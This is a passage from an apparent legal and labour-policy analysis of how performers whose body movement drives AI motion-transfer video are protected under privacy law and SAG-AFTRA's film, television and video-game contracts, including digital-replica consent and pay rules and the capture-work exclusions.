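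The public doesn't have the recordings needed to match a performer's movement, and most people don't know the performer personally. Participants in the Loula study couldn't recognise strangers from their movement, and most viewers presumably couldn't recognise most dancers either. A few stars are exceptions. Many people would think of Michael Jackson if a cartoon bear did the moonwalk, but they would also think of him if the bear's movement came from an impersonator, so they are recognising the step as much as the performer.

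If the law accepted identification by a machine, many performers whose movement drives synthetic video could qualify for protection, but users would be liable for resemblances that no viewer could notice. Requiring recognition by the public avoids that problem but excludes nearly everyone except stars. Recognition by people who know the performer is a reasonable middle position, and it protects her reputation among the people most likely to hire her. However, her witnesses would often be her friends, who may be biased.

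### Proving the source from records

A performer can avoid the argument about recognisability if she can prove which recording the user copied, and ordinary business records may show this. A motion-transfer company may have logged the upload, the account and the time. A capture studio has lists of takes and performers, and a producer may have an invoice for the footage. US courts generally accept such records as evidence if someone with knowledge of the events made them at the time as a routine part of the business.

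The videos can support the records. The dancer's expert could extract pose sequences from her clip and from the synthetic video and compare them frame by frame, without a biometric database or an opinion about her style. Ten seconds at 30 frames a second gives 300 frames to compare. A dancer never repeats a routine with exactly the same timing, so a close match throughout would be hard to explain as coincidence.

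Records of whose movement was used can be hard to get. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, but an anonymous user has to be found first, and the company may have deleted the upload. In the EU, people can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and where it got the data. A record may show that a dancer's clip was in a training dataset, but not that the clip influenced a particular video.

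Proof of which recording was used helps only when a claim depends on the source, as under copyright, performers' rights and contracts that tie payment to the use of a recording. If the legal test is whether viewers can recognise the performer, even complete records of the source don't establish that they can.

### Whether movement is biometric data

Privacy law covers some uses of movement data whether or not viewers recognise the performer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Gait can fit that definition. The strictest rules, which normally require explicit consent or another specific exception, apply only when an organisation processes biometric data to identify someone uniquely.

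A motion-transfer company usually wants the movement, not the performer's identity, so those strictest rules probably don't apply, but the ordinary ones may. A dancer's clip is personal data if she is identifiable in it, and the company then needs a lawful basis to process it, which need not be her consent. A pose sequence stored beside the clip or under her name is probably personal data too. Once someone separates it from both, its status depends on whether the holder could reasonably identify her. The machine results above suggest this is more likely than it sounds, especially for long recordings.

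California's consumer privacy law counts "gait patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information as biometric information, but only if they are used, or intended for use, to establish identity. Illinois lets people sue over biometric data for damages of $1,000 or $5,000, but its list covers only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, not body movement. A tool that maps the driving performer's face to copy her expressions comes closer to being covered, but in 2024 the Ninth Circuit held, in a case against Meta, that the Illinois law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone.

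The GDPR's emphasis on purpose is awkward for performers. Copying a dancer's movement onto a cartoon bear probably doesn't count as biometric identification, but scanning thousands of videos to find the ones her movement drove probably does. The exception for processing that is necessary for legal claims might cover a comparison of two particular videos, but it would be harder to rely on for a search of everyone's videos.

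## Film and television contracts

A contract can give performers, as part of the job, a right to be asked and paid that the law rarely provides. In US film and television, the most important contract is between SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. It covers cinema films and scripted drama, so it does not apply to music videos like "Storm" and "Shroom Clouds".

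SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike for 118 days in 2023, and protection from AI was one of their main demands. The studios accepted part of the union's case during the strike, agreeing in the AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* that using "a performer's likeness to generate a new performance" requires consent and compensation. The final deal also centred on likeness, so it does much more for people with recognisable faces than for people who supply movement. According to SAG-AFTRA, members approved it that December by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%.

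### Replicas of actors and extras

The signed text, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), defines two kinds of digital replica for principal performers, such as actors with lines, and one for background actors, or extras:

- An employment-based digital replica copies the voice or likeness of a performer who is working on the film. The studio makes it with her physical participation, usually a scan, so that it can show her in footage she didn't perform.
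- An independently created digital replica shows a recognisable performer in a role she wasn't hired to play. A studio could make one from old footage without her taking part.
- A background actor digital replica copies an extra, also with the extra's participation, for scenes in which the extra didn't appear.

A studio must give a performer 48 hours' notice before scanning them, or tell them when they are hired if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The performer must also consent in writing and sign or initial the consent separately. Before the studio uses the replica in new footage, it needs the performer's consent to a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". "Running from the explosion in scene 40" would probably be specific enough, but "any use in the picture" probably wouldn't.

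According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, the studio owns a performer's digital replica but can't use it in a different film without getting the performer's consent again and negotiating a fee. The studio can get that consent when it hires the performer only if it names the other films, such as the rest of a trilogy, and describes the use in each.

The consent requirement has wide exceptions. A studio needs no consent if the footage stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", and it can freely adjust details such as timing, speed and wardrobe in editing. Under a footnote that matters more to stunt performers, the consent and pay rules for using an employment-based replica don't apply when the replica does something that would put a human at serious risk, or when viewers can't recognise the performer, as with a masked character. Masked performers contribute little except movement,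 so they are the least able to meet this recognisability test.

Freddy Bouciegues, a stunt coordinator on *Free Guy*, feared that studios would use digital copies to replace "nondescript" stunt performers, according to Inquirer Entertainment's *For Hollywood stunt performers AI spells danger*. The consent rules for scanning would help those performers, because the rules apply even if the footnote exempts later use of the replica. But a stunt performer who agrees to a scan may have no further say over the replica's use in, for example, a shot of a masked character falling off a building.

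### Whether a performer can refuse

SAG-AFTRA said in its FAQs that a producer could refuse to hire a performer who declined to be replicated. The union added that studios had already been making scans a condition of work, but less openly, and that performers would now know about the requirement in time to decide whether they wanted the job.

Shaan Sharma, a member of the union's national board, voted against the deal partly for this reason. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). "It's coercion." His objection is strongest for the film a performer is trying to get into, because an unknown actor with one line is easy to replace and so has no bargaining power. It is weaker for later films, because the studio must get new consent when the performer already has the first job.

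Other members thought the exceptions left too much to the studios' judgement. Justine Bateman, a former board member, thought the union should have blocked synthetic performers altogether, and urged members to vote yes only "if they don't want to work anymore", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The firm noted that nothing in the agreement stopped studios from training AI on members' performances. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told critics that no length of strike would have stopped AI, but conceded that the protections weren't perfect.

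### What a replica earns

When an employment-based replica appears in scenes that the performer would otherwise have played in person, the studio pays her for the days of filming it avoided:

$$\text{pay} = \text{estimated production days} \times \max(\text{her daily rate},\ \text{union minimum})$$

Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day to play a prison guard and pays her $2,000, which is above the union minimum, known as scale. The studio scans her and later, with her consent, uses her replica in a riot sequence that would have taken her four more days to film. It owes her 4 × $2,000 = $8,000 on top of the $2,000 for the day she worked. Her residuals, the further payments performers get when a film moves to markets such as television, also take those four days into account.

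The time the software needs to make the riot sequence doesn't affect her pay. The studio makes the four-day estimate and must do so in good faith using objective criteria, but it can leave out overtime, rest periods and idle days between shoots. If the studio estimated three days instead, she would lose $2,000 unless she and the union successfully challenged the estimate in arbitration.

A studio owes no extra pay to an actor whose fee already covers the additional days, or to one on a large flat fee for the whole film, which the 2023 deal defined as at least $80,000 for a cinema film. It also owes nothing extra when it uses a replica to change a scene the performer played in person, for instance by moving her from the front seat of a car to the back.

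Extras get less than principal performers. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, an extra who is scanned on a day with no other work earns a day's pay, which covers all background use of the replica in the same film. If the studio gives the extra's replica a principal role, it has to pay the principal minimum for each estimated day of work. Studios also can't use replicas to avoid hiring the extras the agreement covers, up to 85 a day on a cinema film, but this rule doesn't restrict the use of replicas beyond that number.

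The formula pays the person whose likeness appears on screen, which in motion transfer is the target. If the studio hired a second performer to act out the riot in a capture suit and transferred those movements to the guard's replica, the guard would still get her $8,000. The second performer's pay would depend on what kind of capture the studio had hired them for.

### Which kinds of capture the agreement covers

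SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a summary the union sent members before the 2023 vote, listed "Confirmed coverage of performance capture work" among the highlights. This was a gain because, according to Turitz (2023) in *What You Need to Know About the New SAG-AFTRA Agreement*, the union had treated capture as work under its contracts but the studios' association had not. The booklet's detailed pages also list several exclusions, all of which appear in the signed memorandum.

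The memorandum covers performance capture actors, who provide "facial emotional expressions and body movements as part of a dramatic performance". It applies when a director directs the performance and the studio intends to use it for a digital character. The clause covers live-action film and television and animated cinema films, but it doesn't mention animated television.

The union's film and television contract defines motion capture as tracking a person's face or body, with or without a director's instructions, to produce "an altered or enhanced image" of a figure that may or may not be human. The definition also mentions reference and composite purposes and the recording of "data of a model". People hired for motion capture "shall not be covered by this Agreement", so it guarantees them no minimum pay, residuals or pension contributions, though they can negotiate their own terms. The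 union's video-game contract treats capture differently.

The memorandum also excludes reference capture and reference modelling without defining them. In animation, the terms usually refer to filming a person so that artists can study their movement. Turitz wrote that the AI protections apply to reference capture, but his claim contradicts the signed text.

The provisions on digital replication and alteration "shall not apply" to performers doing performance capture. These performers therefore have union jobs but not the consent and pay rules that the strike is best known for.

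| Type of work | Scale and other union terms | Replica rules |
|---|---|---|
| Acting, dancing or stunts on camera | Yes | Yes |
| Performance capture | Yes, with some benefits removed | No |
| Motion capture | No | No |
| Reference capture or modelling | No | No |

The benefits removed from performance capture include extra pay for playing several characters in a day, so one actor can play a group of goblins for a single day's fee.

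### What the exclusions cost

Suppose the actor who played the guard plays a troll in performance capture, again for one day at $2,000. The studio uses her recorded movements to animate the troll in scenes that would have taken four more days to perform. Under the formula, she would have earned $8,000 for the guard's replica, but she earns nothing for the troll, and the studio doesn't need the consent that the replica rules require. An older rule requires studios to get consent and pay before reusing clips in which a performer appears. She could argue that the rule covers capture data, but a studio would reply that she doesn't appear in a clip of a troll.

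Performance capture exists to turn an actor into something else, and Turitz thought it wouldn't make sense to apply the replica rules to it. An actor who takes a job playing a troll has already agreed to be altered into one, so asking for separate consent would be pointless. But this reasoning only justifies letting the studio animate the scenes she acted. Scenes she never acted raise the same concern as the guard's riot sequence, for which the studio does have to get consent and pay.

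The definitions of performance capture and motion capture overlap, so whether someone gets union pay could depend on which label the studio chooses. For example, a dancer in a capture suit might play an enchanted broom in a fantasy film. The union would point out that the memorandum gives performance capture actors who dance or do stunts the terms for dancers or stunt performers, so the negotiators must have expected physical work to count as performance capture. The studio could answer that a broom has no face, and that the definition of performance capture requires facial expressions as well as body movements. The union seems to have the better argument if the dancer is following a director's instructions in a dramatic scene, but the studio would almost certainly win if she is recording a set of generic walks, turns and falls.

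Neither definition requires a capture suit. Motion transfer software tracks people's movements in ordinary video, which fits the definition of motion capture quite well. A producer who films a dancer on a phone to drive an invented character could describe the job as motion capture. The producer might also call the clip reference footage, since ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 accepts video as a motion reference. The exclusion for reference work matters more now that software can copy movement from footage joint by joint. Animators used to have to study the footage and redraw the movement by hand.

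The agreement does not cover people who supply movement without acting, or people whose movement a studio records only for reference. It also does not cover a dancer whose clip the studio finds online, because the studio never employed her.

A dancer is better off if the studio hires her to perform on camera and only later replaces her body with software, because the memorandum requires her consent before the studio digitally alters her recorded performance. The studio might rely on the exception for footage that stays substantially as performed, since her movement hasn't changed, but her claim looks stronger because the exception refers to the photography, and her body no longer appears in the footage. The rule lets her refuse the alteration but doesn't set any payment.

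### The 2026 agreement

The 2023 agreement expired on 30 June 2026. The next one runs for four years instead of the usual three, until 30 June 2030. Members approved it with 91.42% of the vote, on a turnout of 19.25%, about half that of 2023.

It strengthens the replica rules in several ways, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

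- A studio needs an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, although it doesn't have to volunteer the reason when it hires them.
- During a strike, a studio can't use a replica in any way that requires consent if the performer could refuse to work. In 2023 the union had told members that consent they gave before a strike would still count.
- A replica that a studio makes from the film's own footage, without a scan, now clearly counts as employment-based.
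- When a studio relies on the exception for footage that stays as "scripted", it must use a script that the performer had by the last day she performed the scene.
- The minimum for an independently created replica is now the day performer rate, and the performer can earn residuals.

The 2023 exclusions very probably still apply. The association's summary lists no change to the capture terms. It is only an excerpt, so this doesn't prove that the terms stayed the same, but a union that had won replica rights for capture actors would have had good reason to publicise it. The 2023 memorandum also shows that old terms in these deals continue unless the new deal changes them.

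If so, the strike rule has a gap. It only restricts uses that require consent, and reusing performance capture data doesn't require it. A studio could keep animating the troll from stored recordings while the actor who played it was on strike.

Other additions also leave out movement data. Studios may no longer use performers' fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except security, but the summary doesn't mention gait or pose data. A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a public AI generator on members' performances must notify the union and discuss payment, "if any". The rule doesn't require the performers' consent, and it doesn't appear to cover a studio that trains its own model.

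SAG-AFTRA's four-year agreement with studios includes choreographers for the first time, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. They negotiate their own fees, but studios add pension and health contributions. A choreographer could now have union coverage on a film while the dancer who performs the steps for motion capture has none.

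### The new test for synthetic performers

Under the 2023 agreement, a studio that used a synthetic performer in place of a human one had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". Under the 2026 agreement, studios also accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and commit not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that it adds this value over both a live actor and a digital replica. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can take it to arbitration and ask for more than a human performer would have earned.

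The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Studios had refused a simpler rule, the "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. It would have made them pay into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and possible arbitration to take about a month, and thinks the delay and the risk of losing will discourage studios. Critics inside the union consider "significant additional value" too vague and expect studios to test it, RedShark News reported.

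The comparison with replicas is the strongest part of the test. Crabtree-Ireland says there is very little difference between what a replica and a synthetic performer can do. If he is right, a studio will rarely be able to show that it needs a synthetic performer, except perhaps when the character is supposed to be artificial. A synthetic performer that copies a dancer's routine would have trouble passing, because the studio could hire a dancer and use a replica of her. That could create work for a dancer, though not necessarily for the one whose routine was copied.

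### Whether a figure driven by a real body is synthetic

The 2023 memorandum defines a synthetic performer by four conditions:

1. The figure gives the clear impression of being a real performer, but not one whom people can identify.
2. No human provides its voice.
3. It isn't a digital replica.
4. The studio hasn't employed anyone in the role it plays.

The 2026 summary shortens the name to "Synthetic" and gives a similar definition, again with an exclusion for human voices and no mention of human movement. A figure that copies a real person's movement can therefore still be synthetic, depending mainly on whom the studio hired.

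| Source of the movement | Is an unrecognisable human figure synthetic? | What the agreement gives the driving performer |
|---|---|---|
| Actor hired for performance capture in the role | No, because the studio employs someone in the role | Scale and residuals, but not the replica rules |
| Person hired for motion capture | Unclear | Nothing |
| Clip from the internet or a library of stored movement | Yes, if the studio hires nobody for the role or its voice | Nothing |
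| The same clip, with a hired voice actor | No | Nothing, though it covers the voice actor |

The motion capture case is unclear because a studio could make two conflicting arguments. It could say that it had employed someone in the role, so the figure wasn't synthetic and the union had no right to bargain. It could also say that the person was doing motion capture, so the agreement didn't cover them. The union would answer that someone outside the agreement can't be the performer who fills the role, which seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

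Studios have long generated non-human characters without union performers, and the memorandum exempts these characters from its rules on synthetic performers. A studio could animate a cartoon bear with a stranger's dance clip, and those rules would not require it to tell the union.

In its FAQs, SAG-AFTRA told members that a synthetic performer must be "wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer". A figure that copies a dancer step for step is arguably based on her. But the signed definition doesn't contain those words, and it excludes figures with a human voice without a similar exclusion for figures with human movement. An arbitrator would probably treat that difference as deliberate.

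The union may not want to win the argument that a figure driven by a dancer's movement isn't synthetic. If it won, a figure in which nobody could recognise the dancer still wouldn't be a replica, so neither set of rules would apply. The studio could then use the figure without notifying the union or showing any additional value. If the figure is synthetic, the union can at least bargain over it. The 2023 text doesn't require any of the resulting money to go to the dancer, and when members asked who would be paid, the union said it still had to work that out.

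## Video-game contracts

The film agreement explicitly excludes motion capture. The Interactive Media Agreement, SAG-AFTRA's contract with video-game companies, defines performers more broadly, as people who "speak, act, sing, or in any other manner perform", on or off camera. SAG-AFTRA maintains that this includes people whose movements a computer records. The companies disputed how much of this work the definition covers, and the dispute helped cause a strike that ran from July 2024 to June 2025. The deal that ended the strike gives performers new rights over digital replicas, but few of those rights apply to someone who supplies only movement. The deal also leaves open whether such a person is a performer.

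### Performance or data

Games use movement in smaller pieces than films do. *Video Game Performers Want Their Work Protected From Unregulated AI* (Parvini, 2024) describes how actors in marker-covered suits record walks, runs and attacks, which animators chain together so that a character responds to whatever the player does. Noshir Dalal, who played Bode Akuna in *Star Wars Jedi: Survivor*, swung a sledgehammer so many times in one day of capture that he tore a tendon in his forearm.

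As the strike began, the union's chief contracts officer, Ray Rodriguez, told reporters that the companies didn't necessarily regard everyone who does movement work as a performer under the contract. Fortune (2024) reported that the companies had told the union this "point blank", and Rodriguez said they treated some physical performances as "data".

If a stunt performer's sword fight counts as a performance, the contract entitles her to scale, health and retirement contributions, and more pay when the company reuses the fight in another game. If it counts as data, she gets whatever she agreed to for the day, and the company can use the file as freely as a texture or a sound effect.

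The word "data" comes from the union's account of the talks. Audrey Cooling, who spoke for the companies, told Parvini that they had offered consent and fair pay to anyone employed under the contract whose performance AI reproduced. Her statement and Rodriguez's can both be true, because a company that thinks a stunt performer supplies data would not consider her employed under the contract or her work a performance.

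The best argument for the companies' view is that players never see what a movement performer did in the studio. She might record twenty ways of breaking into a run, which the game selects and blends as the player presses buttons. In its comparison chart of 11 March 2025, SAG-AFTRA accepted that nearly all movement during gameplay works like this. But the chart also describes how games have long assembled dialogue from an actor's recorded words and phrases, and the companies' offers treat voice work as performance. It is hard to see why assembling a fight from fragments should turn a performer's work into data if assembling speech that way does not. The companies have a better case for the most generic recordings, such as standing still or turning on the spot, where there is little to direct or interpret.

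Dalal told Parvini that players spend far more time controlling characters than watching scenes, so they interact with the work of "movers" and stunt performers much more than with his own acting.

The union tried to settle the question by adding the word "move" to the contract's definition of performers. It had already obtained similar wording in a separate agreement for dubbing independent games into other languages, which affirms that "Performer" includes people who do motion capture and performance capture (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). The big companies didn't accept the change. Instead, the two sides agreed to "reserve their respective positions" on what work the contract must cover, and to state that the new AI rules neither expand nor reduce that coverage. An employer can therefore still argue that a particular day of movement work falls outside the contract, and the performer may have to win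 that argument before the rules below help her.

### How the terms changed

Negotiations began in October 2022. SAG-AFTRA members authorised a strike in September 2023 with a 98.32% vote, according to Celluloid Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Members Who Work on Video Games Go on Strike*. The article lists Activision, Electronic Arts, Disney, Take 2 and WB Games among the companies negotiating.

SAG-AFTRA published the disputed terms during the strike. Its March chart printed both sides' contract language next to the union's explanations. A second chart, *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), set out the union's reply to an employers' offer of 30 April. The union wrote the explanations to persuade its members, so they aren't neutral, but the contract language shows what each side was prepared to sign. SAG-AFTRA also published the companies' last offer, of 9 May, as *Last,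 Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025).

The sides reached a deal on 9 June, and the union suspended the strike two days later. Members approved the deal by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms* (2025), and it runs until 31 October 2028. Two law firms' accounts of the ratified agreement match the 9 May offer on the main terms for movement, though the negotiators changed some details in the final month.

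### Business records or recognisable output

The companies and the union agreed that a performer must consent to a digital replica, but disagreed about how to tell whose replica it is. In March the union proposed that a replica should be "readily identifiable as or attributable to" a performer "through contracts or other regular business records". Under this standard, a payroll sheet showing who wore the capture suit would have been enough to identify the performer. The union took the standard from its agreement for animation, where audiences also rarely see the actor.

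The companies wanted the new performance itself to be "objectively identifiable as that specific Performer (including in the role of a character)". Rodriguez explained the problem for movement performers in an interview quoted by Kotaku's *Here's What The Video Game Actors Strike Might Mean For Fortnite*. "You could be doing the stunts that form the movement for Spider-Man," he said, but the player sees Spider-Man.

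There is a reasonable case for the companies' test. A company might train a movement model on sessions with 200 people and use it to generate a walk that resembles nobody in particular. If records were enough, all 200 might claim that the walk was attributable to them. The union's wording would have limited such claims by also requiring the replica to be an electronic representation of a performer, but the companies could have expected arguments about what that meant. The companies also told the union that they lose track of performances during development, except for voices and acting in cutscenes (the film-like scenes between stretches of gameplay). If so, the records the union wanted to rely on wouldn't always exist.

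The union's May chart lists "objective identifiability" among its concessions, and the ratified agreement keeps the phrase without defining it. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) concludes that a company can apparently use AI and a performer's likeness without triggering the replica rules if the result isn't objectively identifiable as the performer. Davis+Gilbert, an advertising and media law firm, also expects companies and the union to argue about what the phrase means.

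"Objectively" at least means that a company's own opinion shouldn't settle the matter. A performer could offer expert evidence, such as a software comparison of her movement with the character's, but experiments on recognising people by their movement have had uneven results, so she couldn't count on winning. The words "including in the role of a character" help lead actors most. If a company generated new scenes for Bode Akuna, players would recognise the character, and Dalal could argue that this identifies him. But a character's stunts may come from several people, none of whom players associate with the character.

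The contract also kept a phrase the union had objected to, under which a replica counts only if the company uses it "in lieu of" the performer. In the talks, the companies said that they had always created some expressive characters without actors. The union feared that they would cite this to argue that a replica hadn't replaced anyone, even if they had made it from a performer's work and people could recognise her. A company might claim, for example, that its animators would have drawn the movement by hand.

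### Blended movement

A game character often combines several people's movement. One performer may supply the run, another the sword strokes and a third the falls, and software blends them where they meet. The companies define a replica as one of "a specific Principal Performer" (roughly, anyone but a background actor) that the company made "primarily" from her performances. According to the union's March chart, the companies confirmed when asked that "specific" meant one actor for one character. The union warned that a performer could therefore lose her protection if her movement was blended with others', and that "movement performance is almost always blended".

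Suppose a company generates a new fight scene from two performers' recordings. If it uses both performers' recordings equally, neither performer is the primary source, so the scene may not contain a replica. If one performer supplied 80% of the recordings, she meets the primary-source part of the definition, but the blending has made her harder to recognise. The company chooses the mix, and it could avoid the replica rules unintentionally by following normal animation practice.

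The union didn't push this point very hard. Its March proposal required companies to tell performers about plans to blend their voices, but not about plans to blend their movement. By May it had dropped even the voice requirement.

### Cutscenes only

By definition, a visual digital replica must generate performances "in scripted cinematic content", which in a game mainly means cutscenes. The definition doesn't cover movement that a company generates for gameplay, however closely it resembles the performer's own. The March chart shows that the companies asked for this limit, while the union proposed payments for both kinds of movement. The ratified agreement kept the limit, according to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a review of the full text by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

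This is a modest restriction for a dramatic actor, since most of the acting is in cutscenes. A stunt performer or dancer loses much more because she may do nearly all her work for gameplay. A company would need her consent to generate a new ten-second duel for a cutscene, but it can generate hundreds of new sword strokes for gameplay without asking her.

The agreement protects voices better than movement when AI generates them during gameplay. Some companies want characters that speak new, AI-generated dialogue to players, and the agreement requires consent and at least 750% of scale for this. In March the union had also asked for one scale payment per game per year for movement that AI generates while someone plays. It complained that the companies offered nothing and wouldn't discuss it, although developers had already demonstrated the technology publicly. The final offer has no such payment,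 and its rules on real-time generation apply only to "voiced dialogue".

Where the definition covers a performer's movement, she gets much the same consent and pay rules as for film replicas, including pay based on the company's estimate of the days she would have worked. The union wanted performers to receive a list of completed shots after each session so that they could check these estimates. The companies refused but agreed to report, within 90 days of a game's release, how they had used a replica and calculated the pay.

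### The buyout that performers rejected

The companies' 30 April offer included a buyout for replicas. For at least 600% of scale, a company could have generated unlimited dialogue, or unlimited cutscene performances in a specific role, for three years. It could then have renewed for another three years by paying again.

The union objected to the buyout because it was optional for the company, which would choose it when it cost less than paying by the session. A company that wanted four sessions' worth of new material would pay for four, but one that wanted 40 would offer the buyout, at six times scale, and save 34 sessions' pay. Six times scale may sound generous, since most performers work fewer than about seven sessions under the contract. The performers with the most to lose were those who work 10, 40 or 70 sessions on a game, and the union said they included some movement performers.

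At a members' meeting, 88.8% voted against the offer. The companies then removed the buyouts, as SAG-AFTRA acknowledged. They also dropped a requirement that performers repay part of their fee if they withdrew consent during a strike, according to TheWrap's *Video Game Companies Send 'Last, Best and Final' Counteroffer to SAG-AFTRA*. The final deal lets performers suspend their consent during a strike.

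### Movement from outside the contract

A company can also build a replica of a performer from material that the game contract doesn't cover, such as a podcast, a film or a clip on YouTube. The agreement calls this an independently created digital replica. In March the companies proposed to apply the AI rules only to work that performers recorded under the new contract, which would have left out everything else. By May they were offering limited rights over outside material, and the union's chart described four "gates" through which a performer would have to pass:

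1. **Union work.** She has worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the past three years.
2. **Input.** The company made the replica from her vocal, audiovisual or live-action performances, or by typing her name into a generative AI system. "Audiovisual" means voice and movement together.
3. **Output.** The replica gives a vocal performance, an audiovisual performance in scripted cinematic content, or a live-action performance.
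4. **Recognition.** People can objectively identify her voice, or, in live action, her visual likeness.

A performer must meet every condition to get anything from the contract. For example, a dancer who worked on a union film last year might post a solo on Instagram, and a game company might run the clip through a motion-transfer tool and sell the result as a dance for players' characters. Her union work meets the first condition. She might meet the second by arguing that a filmed dance is a live-action performance. She fails the third, because an animated character dancing in silence is none of the three kinds of output, and the fourth, because neither her voice nor her appearance is in the game. Most people who post dances online have never had a union job, so they fail the first condition.

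The union's own proposal would not have helped either dancer, because the union had agreed to exclude replicas made mainly from visual-only performances that no SAG-AFTRA agreement covered. In March, it had wanted the rules to apply regardless of where or when the performance originated.

The ratified definition differs from the May wording. Davis+Gilbert report a new rule about how much contract-covered material a company can use before the ordinary replica rules apply, and describe outside replicas as "vocal or visual", so some of the limits on movement may have loosened. But people must still be able to objectively identify the performer, and that requirement alone excludes most people whose clips drive an animated character.

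In their final offer, the companies also acknowledge that the rules don't cover every kind of replica and promise to obey the law on the rest. For those replicas, a dancer in the US would mostly have to rely on the right of publicity, which depends on whether the dancer is recognisable.

### Processing practices

The agreement requires neither consent nor payment for what it calls processing practices, even when it clearly covers the performer's work. These are ways of "processing, editing, rearranging, altering, or manipulating" recorded material. The agreement's list of examples includes noise reduction, changes to timing and speed, layering, stitching, extending, animation cleanup and retargeting. The two sides had agreed on this list by the time of the March chart.

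Retargeting, which fits recorded movement to a different body, is a central step in motion transfer. A game company can record a stunt performer, retarget her movements to a troll, a child or a robot, and owe her nothing beyond her pay for the session. The union accepted this to avoid obstructing ordinary game development. Its decision was reasonable because game characters almost never have the performer's proportions, so companies were retargeting captured movement long before generative AI.

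The exemption depends on the purpose of the processing, not the technology. The agreement defines generative AI broadly enough to include current motion-transfer tools, since they learn patterns from data and produce content based on them. But a company that uses one of these tools to put a recorded fight on a new character could say that it is only retargeting. The list of examples is also "without limitation", so a company can argue that similar techniques qualify. "Extending" is perhaps the listed term most open to interpretation. Lengthening a run by repeating a few strides is clearly ordinary editing, while asking an AI model to continue a dance for another minute looks more like creating a new performance, and the agreement doesn't say how to distinguish the two.

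The replica rules would not cover most motion transfer even without this exemption, because a replica must generate performances that the performer did not previously record, and motion transfer reproduces one that she did. A company that puts her recorded movement on ten new bodies therefore falls outside the rules.

The table shows how this works for a stunt performer who records a sword fight for one game, assuming the contract covers her work.

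| What the company does in the same game | How the agreement treats it | Consent and extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fits her fight to a nine-foot troll | Processing practice | Neither |
| Joins her sword strokes to another performer's footwork | Processing practice | Neither |
| Generates new sword strokes for gameplay from her recordings | Not a replica, because it isn't scripted cinematic content | Neither |
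| Generates a new cutscene duel in which people can identify her | Visual digital replica | Both |
| Generates the same duel from a blend in which nobody can identify her | Not a replica | Neither |

Nor would suspending her consent during a strike stop a company from retargeting her stored movement.

### The Secondary Performance Payment

Movement performers gained a payment for the use of their work in other games. Game companies had long had to pay for Integration, the use of an excerpt of a performance from one game in another, but this was hard to apply to movement because the companies said they couldn't always tell which performer a clip had come from. Under the new Secondary Performance Payment, a company owes a single sum for each session when it uses what a performer recorded, apart from any voice-over, in another of its own games.

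The proposed rates changed during the talks. In March the companies offered 100% of scale per session if they paid at the time of the session and 110% if they paid later. The union demanded 500% per session from companies that don't keep track of movement. By May both sides' texts set the rate at 125% of scale per session if a company paid within 90 days of the session, and 135% after that. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI* confirms that the deal included the payment. The final rates are very probably the May rates, since neither side was still disputing them.

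Take a performer who works three sessions and call scale $S$. The final payment is

$$3 \times 1.25S = 3.75S \quad\text{or, if the company waits,}\quad 3 \times 1.35S = 4.05S$$

The table compares the proposals and gives a dollar value for each. The values use a scale of $1,102, the full rate in SAG-AFTRA's (2025) rate sheet for independent games.

| Terms | For three sessions | In dollars | What the company gets |
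|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, March 2025 | 3S at once, 3.3S later | $3,306 or $3,637 | The right to "reproduce" the performance in its other games |
| Union, March 2025 | 15S | $16,530 | Use in any game, including for replicas and AI-generated movement |
| Final rates | 3.75S at once, 4.05S later | $4,133 or $4,463 | Use of the performance in its other games |

These sums pay for different things, so the union did not simply settle for a quarter of its demand. The 15S would have bought the right to make replicas and generate new movement, including movement that AI creates during play. Under the final terms, a company still has to get consent and pay separately for a replica. The union's notes describe its figure as "total pay", so the 15S may have included the performer's ordinary fee for the three sessions, which would leave 12S in extra pay. Both companies' figures are in addition to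 that fee.

In March the union also offered an option under which companies that did keep track could have paid one scale payment for each session they used in each later game. That comes to 3S for one later game, which is less than the final rate, and 15S for five, while the Secondary Performance Payment stays at 3.75S or 4.05S. In May the union described the Secondary Performance Payment as "an in-perpetuity buyout", and a company that reuses the same fight in every sequel benefits most from it.

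It is less clear whether the payment covers AI-generated movement. The union wanted the definition to include "generating new Material" from a performance, and described the payment as a way to protect performance-capture actors from being fully displaced by generative AI. The companies' final offer leaves out "generating new Material" and refers only to using the "results and proceeds" of a performance. A performer could argue that training a movement model on her performance counts as using it. The company would reply that the new game contains none of her recorded movement.

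The new payment may also be worth less than Integration to performers who earn more than scale. The union put Integration at 125% to 135% of a performer's total pay, while the new payment is a percentage of scale. A performer who earns twice scale would get at least 2.5 times scale per session from Integration and 1.25 times scale from the new payment. Under the final offer, performers can't receive both for the same excerpts, and it isn't clear that they could insist on the larger one. The union complained in May that the companies were trying to use the new payment as a discount on Integration.

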